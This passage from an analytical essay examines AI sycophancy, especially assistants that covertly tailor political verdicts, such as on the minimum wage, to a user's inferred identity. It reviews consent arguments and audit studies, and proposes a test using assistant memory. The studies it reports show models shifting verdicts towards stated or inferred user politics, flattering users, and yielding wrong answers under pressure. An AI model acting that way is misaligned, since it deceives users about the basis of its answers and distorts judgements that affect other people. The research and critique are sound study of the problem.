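None of this is direct evidence that people want tailoring. The experimenters decided in advance whether a model would approve, and its verdict didn't depend on a profile of the participant. The approving model would presumably also have sided with the other person in the quarrel if they had consulted it, but the experimenters didn't tell participants this or ask whether they would mind. The April update is slightly closer to direct evidence, because OpenAI reports in the post-mortem Willison quotes that stored memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although the company had no evidence of a broad increase. But a thumbs-up records only that a user liked an answer, not that they approved of memory's effect on it.

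Asking people directly would help, if the question is specific enough. "Would you like personalised answers to political questions?" is too vague, because someone could say yes while thinking of shorter answers or local examples. A useful survey would describe two users with different politics who get opposite opinions on the minimum wage from the same assistant, then ask respondents whether they want this for themselves. It should also ask whether they would want to know when it happened.

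The newspaper comparison fails here too. A reader who buys a conservative magazine knows its politics, and every buyer of that issue reads the same editorial. To match case (c), the editors would have to write a different editorial for each subscriber, based on what they knew about that person, and present each one as the magazine's considered opinion. Subscribers might well enjoy their copies, but they would be surprised to learn that other subscribers had received different editorials.

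### Why people value agreement

Some people love winning at chess and would rate an evening more highly after a win, but that doesn't mean they want their opponents to lose on purpose. An opponent who secretly threw games would get excellent ratings from them until they found out. They value a win as a sign that they played well, which it isn't if their opponent lost on purpose.

A preference for tailored verdicts may undermine itself in the same way. If the conservative user in case (c) values the model's agreement because it seems to confirm their view independently, they are assuming that the model might have disagreed, and tailoring makes that assumption false. The agreement would give them less of what they wanted as they came to understand where it came from. Agreement that would have come anyway is no reason for greater confidence, as the earlier figures on mirroring advisers show.

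Cheng and colleagues' results fit this account of why people value agreement. In the experiment that varied the label, approval had a larger effect on participants' confidence and reluctance to apologise when they thought the adviser was objective. Participants also rated identical replies higher for quality and trust when they believed a person had written them, which suggests that people care about an opinion's source as well as its content. Neither result is conclusive. The researchers measured perceived objectivity but didn't control it, so some participants may have called the adviser objective because it had convinced them.

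The argument also assumes that people will lose interest in agreement when they learn how readily models give it, and they may not. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the study, told Stanford that users already know that models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". If people know about the flattery in general and still rate flattering replies more highly, their preference is more robust than the chess player's. But people can know that models tend to flatter and still believe that a particular answer was sincere.

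People may also keep wanting something after losing one reason to want it. The argument shows that an informed user can't sensibly treat tailored agreement as confirmation, but it doesn't rule out wanting that agreement for another reason.

### People who want comfort

Some people want support more than an assessment, and they know it. Windows Central reports that Altman told an interviewer users had asked for the old "yes man" back because they had never had anyone in their lives be "supportive" of them. Someone whose mother has just died may ask a chatbot whether they visited her often enough. They may not want a factual answer, and carefully weighing the evidence would be cruel. Similarly, parents praise their children's drawings, and older children value the praise even though they know it isn't a real assessment.

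For such users the agreement has value even if it proves nothing, so the chess argument doesn't apply to them. We also shouldn't dismiss their choice because we think it unwise. The studies in the University of Oxford's *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent* suggest that ordinary people accept consent as valid if the person is capable of deciding autonomously, even when the decision is neither rational nor authentic. If a user types "I've had a horrible day, just tell me I'm right" and the model answers with a balanced review, it has ignored the user's request.

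In case (c), the user's politics don't reveal whether they want agreement. People do sometimes want political comfort. A conservative student with progressive housemates might be tired of defending every opinion and want half an hour with something that shares them. But the user in case (c) asked only, "Is it a good idea?", and nothing in the magazine subscription suggests that they were lonely. The same person may also want comfort at one time and an honest opinion at another. Cheng and colleagues touch on this difficulty in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, their answer to a letter in *Science*. They note that people use AI as an adviser, a neutral outside opinion, an editor and an assistant, often all in one system, and that each role brings different expectations about agreement.

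A model can also usually comfort a user without changing its opinion. It could tell the student that being outnumbered at home must be wearing, and that many thoughtful people share their doubts about the increase, while still holding that the increase is a good idea. Kelley and Riedl's results suggest that this is technically possible, since the models they tested often became more validating while also becoming less accepting of the user's framing.

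Preferences for comfort can form in troubling ways. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, calls consent both extremely important and often suspicious, and discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wishes to what is available. Someone who never had a supportive parent may settle for a supportive program. The wish is still theirs, and taking the program away wouldn't give them a parent. The worry is more pressing when a company trains its models on users' ratings. If people get used to agreement and begin to find ordinary disagreement rude, their later ratings will favour agreement even more, and the company will be appealing to a preference that its product helped to create.

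### Would they have agreed?

A company that can't show that users agreed to tailoring may say that they would have agreed if asked. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and it sometimes matters morally. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes a patient who arrives at a hospital unconscious and needs a blood transfusion. She can't consent, but it seems important that she would have. A second unconscious patient is a Christian Scientist with deep religious objections to transfusions. Neither patient has said anything and both would benefit equally, but treating the second is more troubling.

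Enoch then adds an unconscious patient who would also have refused, but only because he fears needles. Treating this patient seems permissible. Enoch argues that the cases differ because the religious patient identifies with her objection, while the frightened patient doesn't identify with his fear. A transfusion would violate something central to who she is, whereas he might be glad to be rid of the fear.

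Enoch uses these cases to distinguish two reasons why consent matters. One is *nonalienation*, being able to live by the commitments one identifies with. The other is *sovereignty*, having the final say over what is one's own to decide. Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation, because we can respect people's deep commitments by treating them as those commitments would lead them to choose. But it can't serve sovereignty, because when a decision belongs to a person, it doesn't matter what they would have decided in other circumstances.

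A defender of case (c) might appeal to nonalienation and argue that a conservative verdict respects who the user is, because conservatism is one of their deep commitments. That works for some questions, such as whether a user who keeps kosher can eat the prawns, where the user's commitment helps determine the answer. But most conservatives who oppose a higher minimum wage think it would do harm, and their commitment is to a view they believe is true. A model that says "bad idea" because they are conservative, and would have told their neighbour the opposite, isn't taking that belief seriously. These users may also be committed to finding out when they are wrong.

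Sovereignty is a bigger obstacle for the company. The patient's doctors rely on a guess because she can't speak, but the user in case (c) is at the keyboard, so the model could ask. Enoch mentions a relevant example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent it if you took the book without asking. These reactions are consistent because part of what the colleague cares about is that you ask.

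Hypothetical consent also has to be consent to the right thing. Enoch considers the objection that hypothetical consent justifies nothing by itself. If the patient would have agreed because she wanted to live, then her wish to live seems to be what justifies the transfusion. Enoch answers that her reason often doesn't matter. She might have agreed out of fear of death, duty to her family, or a desire to finish a philosophy paper, and in each case it is enough that she would have agreed. With tailoring, the reason can matter a great deal. A café owner who would let the model use their profile to make its assessment more relevant to cafés would not necessarily agree to a verdict chosen to match their politics.

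### What people would want on reflection

Perhaps the company should appeal instead to users' *reflective preference*, meaning what they would want if they knew how the answer was produced and had thought it over. This is a fairer standard than thumbs-up ratings, which people give without knowing what they are approving. Altman seems to have something similar in mind. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* quotes a policy of treating adults like adults, which sometimes includes "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want".

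But the company can't easily combine this appeal with its complaint about paternalism. Enoch argues that a theory may move from what people actually want to what they would want under better conditions only if the move fits the reason for caring about their wants in the first place. The company began by appealing to users' sovereignty, insisting that we respect the choices they actually make. When critics point out that users chose without knowing about the tailoring, the company turns to what informed users would choose. It then replaces the users' decision with its own prediction and gives up the principle that made paternalism objectionable.

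The critics face the same difficulty. If they would forbid tailoring to people who like it because those people would reject it on reflection, they too are replacing users' choice with a prediction. Their objection is stronger if it covers only tailoring that nobody requested. A model that gives its ordinary answer by default, and argues as a conservative for anyone who asks, doesn't rely on either side's prediction about what users would want.

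That default would not be paternalistic in the way Enoch's salt example illustrates. In the example, a daughter who worries about her father's health sometimes won't pass him the salt at dinner, even when he insists. Her motives are kind, but whether he has salt is up to him. A model that refused to give the conservative case to someone who had asked for it would be like the daughter. A model that waits for a request leaves the choice to the user. In case (c), the company is more like a cook who salts one guest's soup in the kitchen because the guest looks like someone who would enjoy it.

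If the company makes its model agree with users because it thinks they will be happier that way, the company is the one being paternalistic, since it has decided for them that they prefer comfort to candour. If it does this to keep them subscribing, it isn't even acting for their good.

Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, denies that ignorance or false beliefs make a person's decisions less autonomous. On that view, a user who renews a subscription to an agreeable assistant, without knowing that it tailors its opinions to them, may be acting with full autonomy. But even if they freely chose to renew, they may not have chosen the tailoring, just as someone who freely buys a house without noticing the damp hasn't chosen the damp.

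Hypothetical consent may still affect how serious the wrong is. Enoch points out that it can make a moral difference without making an act permissible. If the user in case (c) learned what had happened and didn't mind, we would probably think the company had wronged them less than it would have wronged a user who felt betrayed. But the company would have been lucky, since it couldn't have known beforehand how the user would react.

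### People outside the conversation

Even a user's informed and enthusiastic consent wouldn't settle the matter, because the replies also affect other people. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the other person in the quarrel took no part in the chat. Approving replies were less likely to mention that person's perspective, and participants who read them were less willing to make amends. If both people in a quarrel consult agreeable assistants, each may wait for the other to apologise.

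The minimum wage affects even more people outside the conversation. Suppose a café owner and one of her waiters ask the same assistant about the increase, and its memory of each user includes their politics. It tells the owner that the increase is a bad idea and the waiter that it is a good one. When they discuss it the next morning, each believes that a well-informed adviser with no stake in the matter has backed them. They disagree more than before, though neither has learned anything new about wages. Either might also conclude that the other is being stubborn or dishonest, since the evidence had looked so clear.

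The employer and the waiter may not mind getting tailored answers, and both may have given theirs a thumbs-up. But voters decide on minimum wages together, and they rely to some extent on each other having heard opposing arguments. The employer can waive their own claim to a candid answer, but not the waiter's interest in the employer hearing the best case for higher pay. One tailored answer adds little to the quarrels and partisan newspapers that existed long before chatbots. The worry is about the combined effect of many such answers, which nobody can measure by asking users whether they are satisfied.

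A defender of tailoring could argue that scale is a reason to tailor. If hundreds of millions of people consult the same few models and get the same verdict, any error or slant in it spreads to all of them at once. Tailoring at least preserves a variety of opinions in the country. This is a serious objection to models that give a single verdict on every contested question, particularly if their untailored answers lean to one side. But a common verdict is easier to challenge than tailored ones, because a journalist or rival expert gets the same answer as everyone else and can publicly explain what is wrong with it. Tailoring also preserves variety only by repeating people's existing opinions back to them, which leaves their mistakes uncorrected. A model could protect variety better by setting out the strongest arguments on each side and explaining which facts and values the sides disagree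 about.

Competition for users is unlikely to correct the problem, because some of the harm falls on people outside the conversation. In a letter to *Science* quoted by Simanaitis (2026), Shaoshuai Meng calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of the feedback that developers train on. Cheng and colleagues think that market forces alone probably won't reduce its harms, since the behaviour that distorts people's judgement also brings them back. They suggest that regulators could require companies to audit a model's behaviour before release, and that developers should train for longer-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction. To detect tailored political opinions, an audit would have to compare a model's answers across users as well as measure how often it takes the user's side in a quarrel.

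## What audits show about unrequested tailoring

In most audits of tailoring, researchers tell the model what the user's politics are. In case (c), the model had to infer that the user was conservative from a magazine subscription and a speech in its memory before it could fit its verdict on the minimum wage to the user's politics. Typing "I am a conservative" into a prompt can show that a model's opinions depend on the user's, but not that the model would have guessed the user's politics from everyday details or changed its verdict because of a guess.

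### When users state their politics

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected 30,990 responses. Their main comparison used the 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most in Pew Research Center surveys. Each model got every question with no introduction, again after the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and again after the same sentence with "progressive Democrat" in place of "conservative Republican".

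With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions, depending on the model. For the conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent, and for the progressive Democrat it rose to between 85 and 93 percent. "Closer" means fewer steps along the list of options, on average, from the answers that each party's supporters gave, so a model can change sides on a question by moving a single step near the middle. Scores on the Political Compass Test, which the researchers scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), better indicate how far the models moved. For the conservative asker, GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47, or from fairly left-wing to mildly right-wing. GPT-4o moved only from −1.12 to −0.50.

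The conservative introduction moved the models about eight times as far as the progressive one, partly because answers that were already close to the Democrats' had little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel also think that a survey question with no introduction suggests a left-leaning asker to the model. They took 30 of the most partisan questions and had the models name the option the asker wanted to hear before giving their own answer. The models named the option Democrats favoured 75 percent of the time with no introduction, 87 percent with the progressive one and 19 percent with the conservative one.

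If they are right, the answer the stranger got in case (a) is partly a response to an imagined reader. Comparing it with case (c) would still show that the memory changed the answer, but not that the stranger's answer was free of tailoring. The evidence for an imagined reader is indirect, though, since a model might name the Democratic option as the one the asker wants merely because the model is about to choose it.

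Newer models also respond to a stated ideology, though some respond much less than others. In one part of *Framing the Narrative*, models answered each question on a five-point scale after reading a short self-description that gave the user's race, gender, age, education and political ideology. On average, answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 1.48 points for Qwen 3.6 27B, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the last two of which date from autumn 2026. These averages don't show how often a model gives two users opposite answers. A gap of 0.68 could come from a model that shifts one step on two questions in three, or from one that goes from "agree" to "disagree" on a third of the questions and gives the same answer on the rest.

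Chatbots rarely give people political opinions as a letter or a number, so tests with longer answers are a useful check. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* had 13 models write up to 200 words of opinion on short, factual news items. One item reported that stricter air-quality standards had been followed by more investment in renewable energy and higher costs for manufacturers. In one condition, the model also got a description of the user based on one of Pew's nine groups of American voters. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13 tested, then scored each comment's political slant from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

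All 13 models moved towards the politics of the group described. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved the most, by as much as 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. The scores of Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 3.3 varied by only 4 to 5 points in total. The scoring is approximate, since the judges' ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63) in a check of 100 responses.

The study also gave models a user's opinion without an identity. The models that shifted most in response to an identity generally shifted least in response to an opinion. Some models followed the identity when the two conflicted. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B shifted almost 7 points to the right. The judges agreed less in this condition, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain. A company couldn't defend these answers by saying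 that users like agreement, because the models disagreed with what the user had just said and followed a stereotype of them instead.

### When a label works as an instruction

A user who writes "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be asking for a conservative answer or, read literally, for the model's own view, so the model has to guess. The same difficulty arises in much larger studies. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study of 16 million answers about an election, which described a trade-off between following users' directions and staying neutral. Cen, one of the researchers, suggested that developers start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape it. A user who wanted a conservative answer could then say so.

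Törnberg and Schimmel accept that instruction-following probably explains part of the shift, but deny that it explains all of it. They note, among other arguments, that the models that leaned furthest left at the start also moved furthest right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80 across the six models). They reason that a firmly left-leaning model would resist an instruction to sound conservative, so if the models were only following instructions, those furthest left should have moved least.

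This argument is weak because obedience can explain the correlation as well as deference to the asker can. If every model obeyed by giving roughly the answers a typical conservative would give, they would all end up in about the same place, and those that started further left would move further, which is the pattern Törnberg and Schimmel found. For example, if one model started at −1.2 and another at −0.4, and both obeyed by answering at +0.5, they would move 1.7 and 0.9 points.

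Two of their other introductions provide better evidence. In these, the asker claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or at the Center for American Progress, a progressive one. Neither introduction names an ideology or sounds like a role for the model to play, so the model had to infer the asker's politics, though this is easy for a model trained on a lot of American news. The answers shifted in the same lopsided way, but by less.

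The identity condition in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* comes close to requesting tailoring. The prompt told the model that it was "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below", which a model could reasonably take as an instruction to write with that background in mind. It also told the model not to mention the user's name, persona or social category, so an answer that began "Since you're a conservative" would have broken the rules. The study therefore can't show whether a model would have kept quiet about the tailoring without being told to.

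The study provides some evidence about how visible the slant is. Its judges marked 18 percent of answers as treating one position as the only defensible one when the model had no information about the user, 30 percent when it had an identity and 38 percent when it had a stated opinion. They also marked answers that left out one side's facts or arguments, at rates of 9, 20 and 28 percent. The researchers conclude that tailoring to an identity is harder to detect than tailoring to an opinion. That seems right, but an identity still more than doubled the rate of one-sided omissions. Answers that shifted further also tended to get more marks, so a fair comparison would need identities and opinions that shifted the answers equally far.

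### When the model has to guess

Models seem to make little use of weak clues about a user's politics. *Framing the Narrative* found that demographic details had small and inconsistent effects on the answers, although the study had predicted a shift before data collection because race, age and education are all related to how Americans vote. Stated ideology accounted for 10 to 37 percent of the variation in a model's answers that the other details left unexplained, while no other detail accounted for more than 2 percent. Törnberg and Schimmel got a similar result when the asker claimed to be a retiree filling in a mailed survey. The answers moved to the right by about a fifteenth as much as they did for a conservative Republican.

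This is reassuring for a user about whom the model remembers only age and home town, but less so for the user in case (c), because a subscription to a conservative magazine is much stronger evidence of someone's politics than their age. A model that ignored age but used the subscription would be making a sensible inference, yet it would still be changing its verdict without being asked.

A user's vocabulary can also be a clue. *Framing the Narrative* compared pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in an average of 16.9 percent of pairs for seven models that can be downloaded, and 4.2 percent for three that are available only through their companies. Individual models differed widely. In the multiple-choice version, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9 percent of pairs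 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in less than 1 percent.

These reversals may not come from any inference about the user. One question was whether Britain should send military aid in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and its partner replaced that phrase with "Russia's special military operation". A model might give different answers because the two phrases describe the war differently, whoever is asking. To show that the model was responding to the user rather than the wording, researchers would have to keep the loaded phrase but attribute it to someone else, for example by having the user quote a newspaper they dislike.

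*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* comes closer to everyday use, because the models had to learn about people from their real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, including help with writing, coursework and travel, averaging 90 queries each. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini then explained one possible US government policy on each of ten topics, such as taxes or immigration, with and without the student's past conversations. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views.

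Access to the conversations made no significant difference on average. The researchers also had each model guess the student's politics, and 45 percent of students rated Claude's guess at least somewhat accurate, compared with 71 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. When a student rated the guess very accurate, the explanations written with access to the conversations matched the student's views more closely than when the model had declined to guess, by about 0.4 points on a four-point scale for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini. No one had asked for explanations from their own side, so this is evidence that the models tailored explanations to the politics they inferred.

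This evidence is modest, however. The same students rated both the guesses and the explanations, so part of the link could come from some students rating everything generously. Students whose politics were easy to guess may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their ratings. The models also never had to give a verdict. A model that explains a tax cut to one student and a tax credit to another can convey an opinion through its choice of subject, but it could still give both students the same answer if they asked whether the tax cut was a good idea.

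### Memory in a real product

The closest match to case (c) is a small study of ChatGPT with its memory switched on. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) opened new accounts and posed as imaginary users. Two of these users told ChatGPT their views on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. One had views typical of Republican voters and the other of Democrats, but neither named a party. A third user gave no views. The researchers then started new chats and asked eight questions that weren't directly about any of those four issues.

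ChatGPT's answers matched the politics that the stored views suggested. The Republican user read more about the "economy" and "local" matters, and the Democratic user more about "democracy" and "global" ones. The pattern was much the same when the researchers entered the views as custom instructions, a box in the settings where users can describe themselves. The neutral user's answers had the most words in common with those that the Democratic user got through custom instructions, which fits other evidence that ChatGPT's default answers lean left.

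ChatGPT did not save the imaginary users' political views to memory even when the researchers repeated them up to ten times. It saved them only after the user had defended them in conversation, which took eight messages for the Democratic user's opinion on abortion. The resulting memories therefore described someone who had argued at length about politics, which is a much stronger cue than a magazine subscription.

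The study shows that political information can carry over from one chat to an unrelated question in another. It doesn't establish that ChatGPT's conclusions changed. Mentioning the economy more often may be only a difference of emphasis, and eight questions on three accounts are too few to distinguish a small change in conclusions from the ordinary randomness of the answers. The model tested, GPT-4o, is also now old.

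The larger audits don't fill this gap either. *Framing the Narrative* includes some of the newest models but tests them without memory, and its researchers call the self-descriptions they used a stand-in for personalisation. The team that studied the 38 students couldn't use any company's own memory feature, because companies don't offer it through the interface that researchers use to run large numbers of tests. Instead, the team used a method from earlier research and prompted a model to condense each student's conversations into a profile.

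Those profiles made a large difference when the team tested personal advice. The researchers gave the models accounts of quarrels in which the person asking had behaved badly, then counted how often the replies failed to suggest any wrongdoing. A profile raised that rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4, while the full conversations raised it by 12 and 2. Neither changed the rate significantly for GPT-5.1. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of the increase. Memory features in real products may use different instructions, so their effect on political answers could be larger or smaller.

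### When users argue their case

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Grok adapt to users who never name their ideology. A DeepSeek model played users with five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with each chatbot. In the study, which has not yet been peer reviewed, the chatbots moved towards the user's original position in 60 to 90 percent of conversations.

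The chatbot had little need to infer the imaginary users' opinions, because the researchers had instructed those users to debate it and persuade it to change its position, so nearly every message contained their opinions. Some of the agreement may also have been reasonable. The populist user believed, among other things, that questioning an election is a legitimate democratic act, and the mainstream liberal believed that American elections are overwhelmingly secure. A chatbot could agree with both claims without contradicting itself.

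The questions at the end of each session are more informative, because every user asked them in the same words. One was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave a clear "no" in more than 85 percent of its answers to centrists and liberals, but in 60 to 70 percent of its answers to the populist right-wing user. The other answers tended to hedge, for example by acknowledging "concerns" before reporting that investigations had found no evidence. Grok gave a clear "no" in about 75 percent of its answers to liberals and 65 percent of its answers to the populist user.

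The chatbots hardly adapted their answers on two other questions. ChatGPT almost always answered that vaccines don't do more harm than good, whoever was asking, and it gave everyone the same account of what causes global warming. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt where there is room to hedge and keep to the consensus where hedging could look like medical misinformation. If so, we should expect adaptation on the minimum wage, since economists disagree about it and a hedged answer wouldn't look like misinformation. But on the election question, ChatGPT mostly changed how firmly it denied the claim, and it didn't tell conservatives that the claim was true. Bisbee and colleagues also consider their estimates an upper limit, because their imaginary users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than real people do.

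The same study has a better example of inference, although it concerns food. The imaginary users also asked for restaurant recommendations, though their instructions gave them no opinions about restaurants. The user furthest to the left received 39 percent of ChatGPT's recommendations for health-food and vegan restaurants, whereas each of the five users would have received about 20 percent if ChatGPT had ignored their politics. Grok recommended what the researchers classed as ethnic restaurants about twice as often to centrists and mainstream liberals as to conservatives. Both chatbots apparently used stereotypes to infer users' tastes in food from their politics. Case (c) requires a similar inference in the other direction, from what a person reads to what they think about wages, and the stakes are higher.

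### Evidence of restraint

Knowing more about a user doesn't always make a model more deferential. In Kelley and Riedl's study, personalised replies were less likely to accept the user's framing. But the requests were about personal problems, and a model that questions a user's account of a dispute with their landlord might still adapt its opinion of rent control to suit that user.

A Financial Times analysis found that chatbots pull users towards moderate views. A model can do this and still tailor its answers to each user. Suppose opinions run from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and a conservative at +8 and a progressive at −8 both ask about the minimum wage. If the model answers at +3 for the conservative and −3 for the progressive, both hear something more moderate than their own opinion, but they get opposite verdicts because of who they are.

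GPT-5's answers to the conservative Republican fit this description, since their score of +0.47 is well short of the +2 at the far right of the scale. Whether a chatbot moderates its users depends on how its answers compare with what they already think, while tailoring depends on how those answers compare with what the chatbot would have told somebody else, so an analysis of one can't settle the other.

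### A test of case (c)

The table sorts the audits by what information the model had about the user. It also lists whether the model could have disclosed the tailoring in its answer, since a test that left no room for disclosure can't show whether the model would have disclosed it.

| | What the model knew | What the test shows | Could the answer mention the user's politics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Törnberg and Schimmel, party introductions | The user's stated politics | Response to a stated identity, perhaps partly as an instruction | No, the model chose a letter |
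| Törnberg and Schimmel, think tanks | The user's employer | Inference from a strong cue | No, the model chose a letter |
| *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* | A description of the user's political group | Response to a stated identity | No, the prompt forbade it |
| *Framing the Narrative*, self-descriptions | Stated politics and demographic details | Response to stated politics, with little inference from the rest | No, the model chose a point on a scale |
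| *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* | Two weeks of real conversations | Inference, but in the choice of policy to explain | Yes |
| Bisbee and colleagues | The user's arguments | Response to stated views, with inference about restaurants and books | Yes |
| Karadal and Keküllüoğlu | Stored opinions on other issues | Inference from one issue to another, in a small sample | Yes |

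None of these studies combines an inferred identity, a changed verdict and an answer format that let the model mention the reason for the change. Together they make case (c) plausible, because models change their verdicts when given a user's politics, they can often infer those politics from ordinary conversations, and at least one product has carried political information from one chat into another. But the findings don't show that case (c) happens. A model might respond strongly to a stated identity and hardly at all to one it has inferred, as the weak effects of demographic details suggest.

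A direct test would use an ordinary assistant with its memory on. Researchers would set up two accounts. On one, the user would get help with a conservative magazine subscription and a speech to a local Republican club, and would never mention wages. On the other, the user would get the same help with a gardening magazine and a speech to a gardening club. In new chats, both users would ask whether raising the minimum wage is a good idea, with no instruction to personalise the answer or to avoid mentioning the user.

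Another account would contain the same conservative items but link them to other people, with the magazine as a present for the owner's father and the speech as a cousin's. If this account also got "bad idea" more often than the gardener's did, the political words in the memory would be enough to change the verdict, whoever they described. If only the first account did, the model would be responding to what it had inferred about the user. An account whose owner had openly called themselves a conservative would show how much less the verdict changes when the model guesses the user's politics than when the user states them.

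People who didn't know which account an answer came from would then record its verdict and whether it mentioned the user's politics or the memory. They would need a separate category for answers that state what the verdict depends on, such as "If you care most about small firms, this is a bad idea."

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each account receives 200 answers. The gardener gets "bad idea" 60 times and the conservative gets it 140 times, so the memory has raised the rate from 30 to 70 percent. Of the conservative's 140 "bad idea" answers, 20 mention the user's politics. Even if the memory changed all 20 of those, the other 120 are still 60 more than the gardener's total. At least 60 of the conservative's 200 answers, or 30 percent, would then be covertly tailored.

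The companies could run this test far more easily than anyone else, because they can place a memory directly in a test account and see what the software passes to the model with each question. Outside researchers have to build each memory through conversation, as Karadal and Keküllüoğlu did, and they can't be sure which parts of it the model received.

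## Whether users notice, and whether telling them is enough

Researchers find tailoring by asking the same question from many accounts and comparing the answers, but a user has one account and usually reads one answer. In case (c), the model's verdict on the minimum wage changed because it remembered a magazine subscription and a speech. If the fault there is that the change was covert, we need to know whether people notice such changes unaided and whether telling them would fix the problem.

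### Agreement that passes as sincere

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. Every chatbot opened with a neutral overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Half then adapted to that opinion, giving supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks, while the other half kept presenting both sides. Sun and Wang also varied the tone. Some chatbots complimented participants ("That's an excellent point!"), and others stayed neutral.

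Participants then rated statements such as "The LLM agent is pretending something just to please its users". The table gives the resulting authenticity scores, from 1 to 7. A higher score means the chatbot seemed more sincere.

| | Adapted to the user's opinion | Kept to both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Adapting its opinion made a chatbot seem less sincere if it also paid compliments, but more sincere if it was neutral. The pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.033) but weak, accounting for about 2 percent of the variation in scores that the other factors didn't explain. Participants' comments fit the pattern. Of the people who got both compliments and agreement, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared the chatbot to a human "yes man".

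The University of Florida's summary of the study, *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, concludes that the shifts in opinion became much less noticeable without compliments. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because Sun and Wang don't give separate figures for each tone. They report only that participants' average ratings of how far the chatbot's opinions seemed to move towards theirs were 4.58 for the adapting chatbots and 4.01 for the others. Both averages are close to the middle of the scale, so even people whose chatbot had never changed its position were, on average, undecided about whether it had.

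One participant, a 26-year-old man, noticed that his neutral chatbot was agreeing with him, but he thought this was because he had been "making good points about the future of driverless cars", not because of its programming. The chatbot had been instructed to align with whatever he thought. He was wrong about the basis for the agreement, which is what must be hidden for case (c) to count as manipulation on the hidden-influence account.

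The user in case (c) has even less evidence that the answer was tailored to them. Sun and Wang's participants stated their opinions in the chat and could have seen the chatbot move away from its balanced opening. The user in case (c) has said nothing about wages, and the answer suits them from the first line.

### Bias is easier to see from the other side

People seem to see bias mainly in chatbots that disagree with them. Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Participants saw chatbots that validated their political views as unbiased and ones that challenged them as highly biased. They also enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and chose them when they had a choice.

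Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their view, some with one that questioned it, and some with one with no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, with 1,019 people using GPT-5. The third, with 1,183 people, also used Claude and Gemini.

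Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that a short conversation with the affirming chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These changes are small, and the work had not been peer reviewed when Iyer and Hedrih described it. The chatbot without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, so the results apply to an assistant told to agree, and perhaps not to an ordinary one.

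For case (c), the finding about bias is more troubling than the changes in attitude. Someone who opposes a higher minimum wage will probably be suspicious of an assistant that calls it a good idea, but an assistant that fits its verdict to the user never triggers that suspicion. A newspaper with a fixed slant annoys half of its potential readers, and their complaints alert everyone else to the slant. An assistant that slants every answer towards its reader annoys hardly anyone, so few people complain.

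Users don't seem to rate an assistant lower for agreeing too much, either. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned each of 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini and had them discuss social media moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no added instructions. In separate tests, after repeated pressure from a user who was wrong, the most sycophantic version ended up with the right answer to 8.7 percent of questions, compared with 59.6 percent for the version with no added instructions and 81.9 percent for the one instructed to prioritize accuracy.

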